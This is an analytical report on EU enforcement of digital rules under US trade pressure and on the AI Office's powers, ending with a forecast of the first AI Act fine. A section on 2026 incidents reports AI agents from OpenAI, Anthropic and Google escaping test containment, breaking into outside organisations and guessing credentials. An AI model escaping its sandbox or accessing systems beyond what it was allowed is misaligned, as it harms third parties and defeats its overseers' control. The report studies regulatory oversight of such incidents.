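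Trump's threats continued after the deal. Within days of the joint statement, he again threatened tariffs over digital rules, which he said "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies". ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes the remark with approval. On 5 September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in an antitrust case about advertising technology. Trump responded the same day by threatening an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). Section 301 allows tariffs on countries whose trade practices the US government finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

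After the X fine in December 2025, Greer's office went beyond tariffs by threatening "fees or restrictions on foreign services". It named European companies that could suffer, including Spotify, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral. A Commission spokesperson replied that its rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies", according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*.

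On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor people. One was Thierry Breton, who had overseen the DSA as a commissioner. The other four led organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Breton had left the Commission in September 2024, more than a year before it fined X, so the ban could not affect his decisions, but it could still worry officials who handle such cases now.

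The threats continued in 2026. In June, a day after the EU ratified the trade deal, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). Individual countries levy these taxes, so the Commission could not have met that demand by dropping a case. In July, American lawmakers asked Trump for a Section 301 investigation into the DMA and the DSA themselves (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

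Two days after that report, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. The next day, Trump announced an investigation into EU trade practices and predicted that the penalties against American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Bloomberg's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026) notes that he has carried out some of his tariff threats against large trading partners and retreated from others. He has less freedom to impose tariffs than he did in 2025, because the US Supreme Court has struck down his biggest ones. Section 301 requires an investigation before imposing tariffs, but his administration does use it. In November 2026, for example, USTR (2026) issued findings against 14 economies, though these concerned manufacturing overcapacity rather than digital rules.

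Most recently, on 24 September 2026, the US government asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X and Elon Musk in their challenges to the €120 million fine. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects that the Commission held Musk personally liable and brought in his American companies that are unrelated to X. It argues that this stretches EU jurisdiction too far and ignores the usual legal separation between a company and its shareholders.

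The US request to join X's case over its €120 million fine puts no direct pressure on the Commission, and the judges have no trade deal to protect. But if the court rejects the Commission's broad view of who counts as the provider, AI developers that belong to larger groups could argue for a lower ceiling on their own fines. The first Trump administration also tried to join Apple's case over a €13 billion Irish tax bill but failed, according to 杨's *美国政府支持马斯克，寻求加入X与欧盟1.2亿欧元罚款诉讼*.

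The Commission says political pressure does not affect its work. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that it had "a solid case" against X and that the case would not harm trade talks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

### Were decisions held back?

The best evidence of political delay is Google's advertising case. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, planned to announce the fine on 1 September 2025. *Google's adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions* (Crofts, Vasant and Hirst, 2025) reports that the Commission pulled the announcement hours beforehand, after lobbying from Washington and opposition from the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič. At the time, the EU was waiting for the United States to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15% (Insurance Journal, 2025). *Google's Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump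 Backlash* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) adds that senior figures outside the competition team worried about the decision's severity as well as its timing.

All three outlets relied on unnamed sources, but their accounts are consistent. Macfarlanes' *Google AdTech case highlights growing politicisation of competition enforcement* reports that the Commission's competition spokesperson declined to comment on the apparent delay.

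The delay lasted four days, though one of Insurance Journal's sources had expected up to a month. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission also softened the decision in that time, but the €2.95 billion fine was still substantial.

The episode matters for the AI Act because it shows how trade policy can interfere with a case. The commissioners are collectively responsible for the Commission's decisions, so one with a different portfolio, such as trade, can hold up a colleague's fine. National data protection authorities, which enforce the GDPR, have no trade commissioner who could do this. Jóźwiak argues that central enforcement has made the DSA more exposed to this kind of pressure.

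The evidence on X is more mixed. In April 2025 anonymous sources expected a fine that summer. On 17 July the Financial Times, citing three officials, reported that the Commission had stalled the case while it tried to conclude the trade talks (Reuters, *EU stalls probe into Musk's X amid US trade talks, FT reports*, 2025). But Newman (*EU's X investigation under DSA delayed by procedures, not politics*, 2025) attributed the delay to procedure, while accepting that the Commission had become more careful in discussing its digital cases.

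The dates don't settle the disagreement. If the trade talks had been the only obstacle, the Commission could have fined X soon after the joint statement of 21 August, but it took another 15 weeks. However, the United States renewed its demands on digital rules in October, so the Commission never had a clearly safe time to issue the fine.

Even if politics explains the whole delay from the end of July to 5 December, that is only about four of the 14 months the two-year case spent at the stage after X's reply. The other months would still need another explanation. Bloomberg Government's *EU Probe of Musk’s X Tests Bloc’s Digital Clout in Trump Era* (2025) reported that Virkkunen wanted to finish several investigations, including the one into X, by the end of 2025. She went ahead with the fine against X although the likely reaction was obvious.

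Delaying a fine even briefly can do harm beyond the case itself. Tech Policy Press' *Enforcement of EU's Tech Laws Should Not Be Traded Away* accepts that a delay doesn't mean abandoning enforcement, but warns that it strengthens the American claim that such fines are trade barriers. If the Commission times its fines around trade talks, it will find it harder to argue that they are unrelated to trade.

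### Has the Commission gone easier on American companies?

Two of the three DSA fines were against Chinese-owned marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress. These two fines make up €750 million of the €870 million total, or 86%. Since fining X in December 2025, the Commission has not fined another American company under the DSA. Critics could say the Commission is trying to look tough without provoking Washington. But the fines are also evidence against Trump's claim that EU rules let Chinese companies off.

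Three fines are too few to establish either claim. By the end of 2025 the Commission had issued preliminary findings against five companies: X, Meta, and the Chinese-owned TikTok, Temu and AliExpress. If it had picked three of the five at random to fine, there would have been a 70% chance that at least two were Chinese-owned.

The companies' nationality also overlaps with the type of service they offer. Most of the American companies under investigation run social networks, while Temu and AliExpress are marketplaces whose goods the Commission could buy and test. Jóźwiak calls the marketplace cases "low-hanging regulatory fruit". They concern consumer protection, which detailed EU product laws already define. Cases about human dignity or free expression require more contested judgements, so they are often harder to prove and more likely to draw accusations of censorship.

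Comparing TikTok with Meta helps to separate these explanations, because TikTok is Chinese-owned. If the Commission had been holding back mainly to avoid offending Washington, its case on TikTok's addictive design should have moved much faster than its case on Meta's. The Commission took 24 months to reach preliminary findings against TikTok and 26 against Meta, so the difficulty of the subject seems to matter more than the owner's nationality.

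The Commission has opened Digital Services Act proceedings against Temu, AliExpress and Shein, but never against Amazon, an American marketplace. Amazon may have fewer illegal products or better controls. But without comparable test purchases, outsiders cannot rule out that the Commission has been more cautious with Amazon because it is American.

If political pressure slows cases, it should slow them most near the end, when a fine is close. The table covers the five DSA cases that have had both preliminary findings and an outcome, and splits each case at the preliminary findings.

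| Case | Owner | Months to preliminary findings | Months from there to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (transparency and deceptive design) | American | 7 | 17 |
| Meta (reporting and complaint tools) | American | 18 | 13 |
| Temu | Chinese | 9 | 10 |
| AliExpress (illegal products) | Chinese | 15 | 13 |
| TikTok (advertising archive) | Chinese | 15 | 7 |

The first stage took about 13 months on average for both the American and the Chinese-owned companies. The second averaged 15 months for the American companies and 10 for the Chinese-owned ones. This difference is consistent with political caution, but much of it comes from X's case, which was also the first in which the Commission had to write a non-compliance decision. Meta's case ended in a settlement, so its timing depended partly on when Meta made an acceptable offer.

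The size of the fines is no better evidence. AliExpress has about as many EU users as X and received a fine more than four times as large, but its breaches were different and it probably has far more revenue. All three fines also seem to have been well below the maximum, so American companies are not the only ones to receive low fines.

The Commission has also kept pursuing Meta, issuing three sets of preliminary findings against the company in 2026, the latest on 3 December. Preliminary findings are less provocative than a fine, and the only Meta case to finish ended without a fine. But they are public accusations, and dropping them later would be embarrassing. Whether the Commission goes on to fine Meta in any of these cases would be a better test of whether political pressure has changed enforcement.

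X is the other company to watch, because the Commission's Grok investigation is still open. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 of the chatbot's images showed child sexual abuse, which is plainly illegal. She argues that if the Commission cannot act on those, there is little hope for cases about disinformation or addictive design. However, the investigation is not yet slow by DSA standards.

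### What the Digital Markets Act adds

The DMA is a useful comparison because the Commission enforces it too, and most of the companies it covers are American. In April 2025 the Commission issued its first DMA fines, €500 million against Apple and €200 million against Meta. Trump had announced sweeping tariffs, including on EU goods, three weeks earlier, so the trade dispute did not stop the Commission from fining American companies.

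Those two cases took 13 months. The Commission opened its DMA investigations into Google in the same month, March 2024, but did not fine it until July 2026, 28 months later. Trade tensions may have contributed to the difference, though Google's case covered both its search engine and its app store.

Google's €890 million fine was larger than Apple's and Meta's combined, and it came after more than a year of threats. It was about 0.25% of Alphabet's $403 billion revenue in the previous year, while the DMA allows fines of up to 10%. Despite the pressure, the Commission has kept fining American companies, but the fines have been small relative to the companies' size.

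Nobody can say whether the fines would have been larger without the pressure. The Commission issued its first fines under both the DMA and the DSA after Trump returned to office, so neither law has earlier fines to compare them with. Pressure can also work without leaving a trace or anyone overruling a decision, because an official who expects a hostile reaction may propose a lower fine or choose a different case first. Critics suspect that Ireland's economic ties to technology companies influence its regulator in a similar way.

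### Pressure on the AI Act

Both the US government and European companies have openly opposed parts of the AI Act or its timetable. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. That July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause on the rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" AI systems, which are used in areas such as hiring and medical devices. The Commission replied that there would be no pause.

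Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The resulting law, the AI omnibus of 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not change the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

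Lobbying only partly explains the postponement. The technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were late, and so were the national authorities. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point. The Commission handles enforcement against model developers, so that enforcement did not have to wait for 27 governments.

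The choice of which rules to delay suggests that European industry had more influence on the omnibus than Washington did. The omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, which bind a great many European manufacturers, banks and employers. It gave no extension for the heaviest duties on models, which fall on a few developers, most of them American. However, the model duties were already in force by then and would have been more awkward to suspend.

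The omnibus also made the AI Act stricter in one respect by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing existing ones.

Others want the Commission to move faster. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint is harder to dismiss as anti-American than complaints about content moderation, because Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York.

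Parliament cannot order the AI Office to open a case, but it has some leverage because it helps set the Commission's budget and the Commission needed its approval for the tariff cuts in the American trade deal. US threats are more immediate. The list of possible targets that the US Trade Representative's office published in December 2025 already includes Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer.

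## What can the AI Office do, and what has it done so far?

The AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and test the models, and the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model. The rules on these models don't allow searches of a developer's offices or daily penalties for noncompliance, although the Commission can use both under the DSA. By early December 2026, the AI Office had used only its mildest formal power, requesting information. The Commission was considering its first formal proceedings, against OpenAI and Anthropic.

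### Questions and tests

Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act set out most of what the Commission can do before it fines a developer. Under Article 88, national authorities cannot enforce the rules on general-purpose models, but they can ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own cases.

A case will usually start with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documents the Act requires a developer to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. It must give the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

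The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it requests information, asks for access to a model or orders changes to one. The Commission also talks to platforms under the DSA, but the AI Act makes these talks an official stage of the process.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance if the answers to its information requests are not enough. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can run the tests itself or appoint independent experts.

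The evaluators can ask for access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code. The law firm CMS notes that the Commission's draft procedural rules also listed model weights and hosting infrastructure. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Testers who have the weights could try to remove the model's safeguards and see what it can do without them. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers will probably resist this kind of access most.

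The final rules on access and on choosing experts entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before then, the Commission relied on developers to give access voluntarily. IAPP reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic had declined a meeting about its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said at the time that the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began.

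A panel of 60 independent scientists can also prompt an investigation, a mechanism with no close equivalent in the DSA. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and a third of the members can authorise a request for the Commission to obtain information from a developer. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but ignoring one would be awkward if the model later caused harm.

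### Orders, commitments and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to meet its basic duties, such as documenting the model; to reduce a systemic risk; or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so its power to act on such risks depends on how well its evaluators can test a model. Oddly, Article 93 does not set this condition on withdrawing a model, and requires only that withdrawal be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

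The AI Office's power to withdraw a model goes beyond anything in the DSA. Under the DSA, the Commission can block a platform only as a last resort, by asking a national coordinator to seek a temporary court order. The quick GDPR measures against AI developers worked largely because they threatened the product, so withdrawal may be the AI Office's most useful power even if it rarely uses it.

If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter without issuing an order. Under the DSA, the Commission can accept binding commitments only after opening proceedings, so an AI developer may be able to settle earlier than a platform.

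If the Commission fines a developer, Article 101 requires it to take into account any such commitments and those the developer made under the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's page on the article. Signing the Code could therefore reduce a fine, though the Act does not say by how much. Article 94 also gives developers procedural rights from EU product law, including at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, unless the matter is urgent.

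### How the powers compare with the DSA's

| Power | AI Act (general-purpose models) | DSA (very large platforms) |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Article 91 | Article 67 |
| Examine the technology | Article 92: model access, including source code | Articles 69 and 72: access to databases and algorithms |
| Inspect premises | None | Article 69 |
| Interim measures | In the procedural regulation | Article 70 |
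| Binding commitments | Article 93: to reduce systemic risks | Article 71: on any breach |
| Remove the product from the market | Article 93 | Temporary blocking through a national court |
| Highest fine for a breach | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% of turnover |
| Highest fine for false or incomplete information | Same as for a breach | 1% of turnover |
| Daily penalties | None | Article 76: up to 5% of average daily turnover |
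| Supervisory fee | None | Article 43: up to 0.05% of worldwide net income |

The AI Act is tougher than the DSA on companies that mislead the Commission. The DSA's maximum fine for lying in response to an information request is much lower than its maximum for breaking the main rules, whereas the AI Act sets the same maximum for both. This makes sense for AI models because developers hold so much of the evidence.

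For the same reason, the lack of inspections could be a serious gap. An inspection might turn up documents that the Commission doesn't know to ask for. Still, the Commission's list of its DSA actions records no inspections, so it has managed without them there. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the Commission also reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff.

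The lack of daily penalties matters most after a decision. If a developer ignores an order, the Commission can fine it again, but only after sending new preliminary findings and waiting for a reply. A daily penalty would charge the developer for each further day of delay.

The 2026 omnibus law filled some of these gaps, though apparently only for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes new powers for the AI Office to inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties when it supervises such systems. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The AI Office supervises systems built by the same company as the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. It could therefore inspect OpenAI's offices to check how ChatGPT labels its output, but apparently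 not to check whether OpenAI properly assessed the risks of the underlying model.

Interim measures have a different weakness, which is that the AI Act's articles on models do not mention them. The Commission put them in its own procedural regulation. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* shows that they were already in the draft. A developer could argue that a power to keep a model off the market belongs in the Act itself. Meta and TikTok won their case over DSA fees with a similar argument, that the Commission had used the wrong type of legal act. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out how it can do so in an emergency.

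### Models from before August 2025

Developers that put models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. PPC Land reports that full enforcement against these models starts on the same date. The extra two years spare developers from reconstructing records of training runs they finished before the rules began. The extension covers GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, but not GPT-5, which it released five days after the cut-off.

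The extension matters less each month, because the most capable models now were all launched after the deadline. It could still cause disputes about older models that developers keep updating. A developer might say that the latest version is still the model it launched before the deadline, while the Commission might say that it is a new one.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Three days later, McNeil reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures may describe largely the same team, but if they do not, the total would be about 74.

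The AI Office as a whole has more than 125 staff, according to its web page. The news agency Agence Europe reported, before the office's powers took effect, that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Many of the rest do other work, because the office also promotes AI in Europe and helps national authorities.

The AI Office has 140 staff, less than half as many as Ireland's DPC. But the DPC handles thousands of complaints a year about organisations ranging from hospitals to social networks, while the AI Office closely monitors only a handful of developers. If it monitors five, its 36 evaluators come to about seven per developer. That would be plenty for reading documents but rather few for testing models that change every few months.

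It is unclear how the AI Office compares in size with the Commission's DSA team, but the DSA team has more secure funding, from yearly fees that platforms pay. The AI Office has to compete for money in the EU budget, even though it supervises some of the richest companies in the world. An advantage of budget funding is that developers have no fee to challenge in court.

The AI Office can also draw on outsiders. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying AI systems, has become its lead scientific adviser. Most members of the scientific panel have academic jobs, so they can advise on an investigation but not run one. The Commission appointed them only in June 2026, and in late November they were still deciding the scope of their first work on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control.

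### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Under the DSA, the first request on the Commission's list went to X in October 2023, about seven weeks after the strictest duties took effect. The AI Office had a head start, though, because the rules for AI models had already applied to developers for a year.

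In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes that first year as very cooperative. He says the requests show that the AI Office now expects developers to have finished their preparations, including working out whether their models pose systemic risk and either signing the Code of Practice or complying in another way. The AI Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties under Article 55.

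The documents were titled "Simple request for information", the DSA's name for a request made without a binding decision. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for failing to respond. The Commission has seldom had to use binding decisions to request information from platforms. Its DSA list labels only two requests that way, one to TikTok and one to X.

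Virkkunen told Euractiv that the AI Office had asked the most advanced developers how they protect their models, including the physical infrastructure, from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release. She did not name the companies, but said that not every developer had received a request, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them.

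These questions follow the law fairly closely. For example, Article 55 requires developers to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The question about evaluators tests one of the Code of Practice's main promises, and the answers should show whether developers give outsiders enough time and access to find anything.

The AI Office also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content or had not answered earlier informal questions. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish this summary and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Euractiv had previously found that many summaries contained little information and that some developers had published none.

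Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary of its training data, but judging its security takes expertise and inside information. The AI Office may therefore resolve copyright issues first, much as the Commission resolved the easier parts of its DSA cases first.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the escaped agents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Commission was talking to both companies by 31 July, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

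The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, attributes this account to Euronews, which broke the story on 14 October and covered it under the headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Virkkunen had called a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October, and its members then contributed questions to the requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes what the AI Office asked the two companies:

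- every instance in which a model had breached containment
- whether any of these had affected the EU
- what the company had since changed in its risk assessment and its safety and security practices

The AI Office asked for every instance, which made it risky for the companies to disclose only the incidents already public. If the Office later found another one, it could seek a fine for an incomplete answer without settling the harder questions about risk.

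On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Many requests under the DSA have led to no further action, but here the Commission would be following up some of the most widely reported AI incidents so far.

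Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), one of Google's Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. The Commission's account of the October requests names only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the Commission opens proceedings against only those two, it will need a good explanation for treating Google differently.

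### Does the AI Act cover testing?

Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI models before a company puts them on the market. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were questioning whether the EU needed to update the Act to cover models still in testing. But Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

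The simplest argument for the companies is based on the Act's wording. Article 2 limits the Act to what companies place on the EU market, and a company running a security test inside a laboratory places nothing on the market. EU lawmakers wanted companies to be free to experiment without first satisfying a regulator. If the exemption for experiments stopped applying whenever one went wrong, a developer could not know beforehand whether the Act covered its work.

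Commission officials reportedly look at the effects instead. According to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), they think the exemption no longer protects a company once an escaped agent causes harm outside the laboratory, for instance to Hugging Face's users in the EU. This principle is appealing but hard to find in the Act's text. Article 2(8) does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines this as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and that definition fits an escaped agent poorly.

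The Commission has a better argument, which is that the exemption covers models only "before a company puts them on the market". Faisal reports that Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. If a model was already on sale in the EU when Anthropic tested it, the exemption would not seem to apply to that test. The answer could therefore differ by model, and the Commission would need to know exactly which version escaped and when it went on sale.

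Article 55 also helps the Commission, because the risks it covers include those from a model's "development". If all development were exempt, that word would have no effect. One way to reconcile the two articles is to exempt models that are never released, but require developers to deal with the risks from developing the models they do release. On this reading, the Commission would have a reasonable case over released models and a weak one over the test model.

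The Commission could also avoid much of the dispute by using the incidents only as evidence that the companies knew their models could escape. It can then ask whether they took account of that in assessing the models they sell. Bloomberg's sources suggested something close to this, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The AI Office's question about what the companies have changed also fits this approach.

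The question also helps the Commission because the incidents took place before 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to impose fines. The companies' duties already applied by then, but the companies could argue that it is unfair to punish them for conduct that carried no fine at the time. That argument would not help them if they had failed to correct their risk assessments since.

No court has ruled on this. If courts accept the companies' reading, the AI Office could regulate the models that customers use but would have little power over the most dangerous stage of some experiments. Only a change in the law would then give it more.

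### Who can complain about a model?

The AI Office opened three reporting channels when its powers began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes them:

- a complaint tool, open to anyone, about AI systems that the AI Office supervises
- a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models
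- a channel for "downstream providers", companies that build products on someone else's model, to report the model's developer

The complaint tool covers AI systems but not the models they run on. Article 89 gives only downstream providers a right to complain about a model's developer, and they must identify the rules they think the developer broke and give reasons. A consumer group could complain about how ChatGPT behaves as a product. It has no formal right to complain that OpenAI assessed the model's risks badly, though it can still write to the Commission.

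The right to complain is narrower than under either earlier law. Complaints from noyb led to large fines on Meta under the GDPR, and complaints from BEUC helped to start the DSA case against Temu. The AI Office will not receive the thousands of minor complaints that reach data protection authorities, but it will also have fewer outsiders pressing it to act. Downstream providers may be reluctant to complain, since a company that depends on a developer's model has reason not to annoy that developer.

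Whistleblowers are probably the most valuable of the three groups, because staff may know about a failed test that the company left out of its report, which the AI Office would struggle to discover without inspections. The Commission promises to keep what whistleblowers tell it confidential.

### ChatGPT under three laws

The Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA a week after the AI Office sent its first requests. OpenAI reported 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the designation threshold and well above X's figure. The DSA's strictest duties will apply to ChatGPT from the end of December, so its first DSA risk assessment could be due just as the Commission opens an AI Act case against it.

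OpenAI will then answer to the Commission for ChatGPT under the DSA and for the underlying models under the AI Act. The AI Office also enforces the AI Act's transparency rules for ChatGPT itself, because OpenAI makes both the product and the model. Ireland's DPC is OpenAI's lead authority for personal data.

The overlap may help the Commission, which can inspect premises and impose daily penalties under the DSA but apparently not under the AI Act's model rules. But the DSA covers ChatGPT as a service, so the Commission could not simply use those powers to investigate an internal security test. OpenAI will have to give both teams consistent accounts of a risk.

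The Commission's November list of designated services did not include Claude, so Anthropic is subject to the AI Act and the GDPR but not the DSA's strictest rules.

### High-risk systems and national authorities

National authorities remain responsible for most AI systems, including most high-risk ones. The omnibus law gave the AI Office sole charge of systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of those built into very large platforms. But CADE lists many exceptions, among them AI in regulated products, certain other high-risk systems, and systems for law enforcement, border control, financial institutions and the courts.

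The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes researchers' concern that this division could make enforcement uneven across the EU. It contrasts the GDPR's one-stop shop with the AI Act, which gives no single national authority the lead over a company's high-risk systems. That avoids making one country a bottleneck, as critics say Ireland became under the GDPR, but a company selling the same hiring software in ten countries might have to satisfy ten authorities. The first national investigations of ChatGPT, before OpenAI had a lead authority, showed how such cases can overlap and stall.

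Many countries were also late in naming their authorities. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement in July, it was still reminding governments to name them and give them enough resources. Governments have more time for the high-risk rules, which were postponed to December 2027. But the bans on certain uses of AI, such as manipulating people or unfairly scoring them, are already enforceable, and national authorities are supposed to enforce them for most systems.

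## What do the records predict for frontier AI developers?

If the AI Office moves at the pace of the DSA cases, the Commission will first fine an AI developer between about July 2028 and May 2029. A settlement with a developer will probably come earlier. The first fine is more likely to involve a missing document or an unreported incident than a poor risk assessment alone.

### When would the first fine come?

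The simplest forecast assumes that the AI Act will take as long as the DSA did to go from the first request for information to the first fine. Under the DSA, X received the first request on 12 October 2023 and the first fine on 5 December 2025, 785 days (about 26 months) later, according to the European Commission's list of cases. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, so the same interval would put the first AI Act fine on 17 October 2028.

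The three DSA fines came 574 to 858 days after formal proceedings opened. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission could open cases against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. At the same pace, any fine in a case opened in mid-January 2027 would come between August 2028 and May 2029.

The GDPR record leads to a similar prediction. The GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission first fined a large platform on 9 December 2020, when it ordered Twitter to pay €450,000. Fines under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models became possible on 2 August 2026, and the same interval would put the first one in February 2029.

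| Precedent | Days | Counted from | First AI Act fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temu, first request to fine | 699 | 24 August 2026 | July 2028 |
| X, first request to fine | 785 | 24 August 2026 | October 2028 |
| AliExpress, first request to fine | 987 | 24 August 2026 | May 2029 |
| Temu, opening to fine | 574 | 15 January 2027 (assumed) | August 2028 |
| X, opening to fine | 718 | 15 January 2027 (assumed) | January 2029 |
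| AliExpress, opening to fine | 858 | 15 January 2027 (assumed) | May 2029 |
| GDPR, start of the law to the DPC's first fine on a large platform | 929 | 2 August 2026 | February 2029 |

All seven dates fall within about ten months of each other, but six come from the same three cases, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

A more optimistic forecast would count from August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for model developers began. The first DSA fine came 27 months after X's duties began, which would put the first AI Act fine in November 2027. But the AI Office could not compel anyone to answer during the first year, and this seems to have hindered its work. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, quotes an official as saying that larger providers had been hesitant to share information.

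### How reliable is the forecast?

The dates above are probably too early because they leave out the DSA cases that have not ended in fines. The Commission had opened seven DSA cases by the start of December 2024, and two of them, against X and Temu, led to a fine within 24 months.

If each AI case has the same two-in-seven chance of a fine within two years as the DSA cases, and the Commission opens two in January 2027, the chance of at least one fine by January 2029 is 1 − (5/7)², or 49%. Six of the seven DSA cases are now at least 30 months old, and two of those had led to a fine by that age. At that rate, the chance of at least one AI fine by July 2029 is 56%.

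These percentages assume that the two AI cases succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful because OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents were similar and both cases would depend on whether the AI Act covers testing. If one case stalls, the other probably will too, so the real chance of at least one fine is lower. More cases, for instance over copyright, would raise it. On balance, October 2028 looks somewhat early.

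The DSA cases were also the Commission's first attempts at enforcing a new law. It can now reuse parts of that work, such as its method for setting X's fine, if the EU courts accept it. But the AI Office has its own staff and a different law to interpret, so it will still have to do some of the work for the first time.

### Will the old causes of delay return?

Disputes between national authorities will not slow enforcement, because the Commission decides alone. A single regulator can act quickly. France's data protection authority handled a case against Google alone, because Google had no lead authority for it, and fined the company €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months after the GDPR began to apply. This does not justify forecasting earlier decisions under the AI Act. The Commission also decides alone under the DSA, so the DSA timings already reflect that speed.

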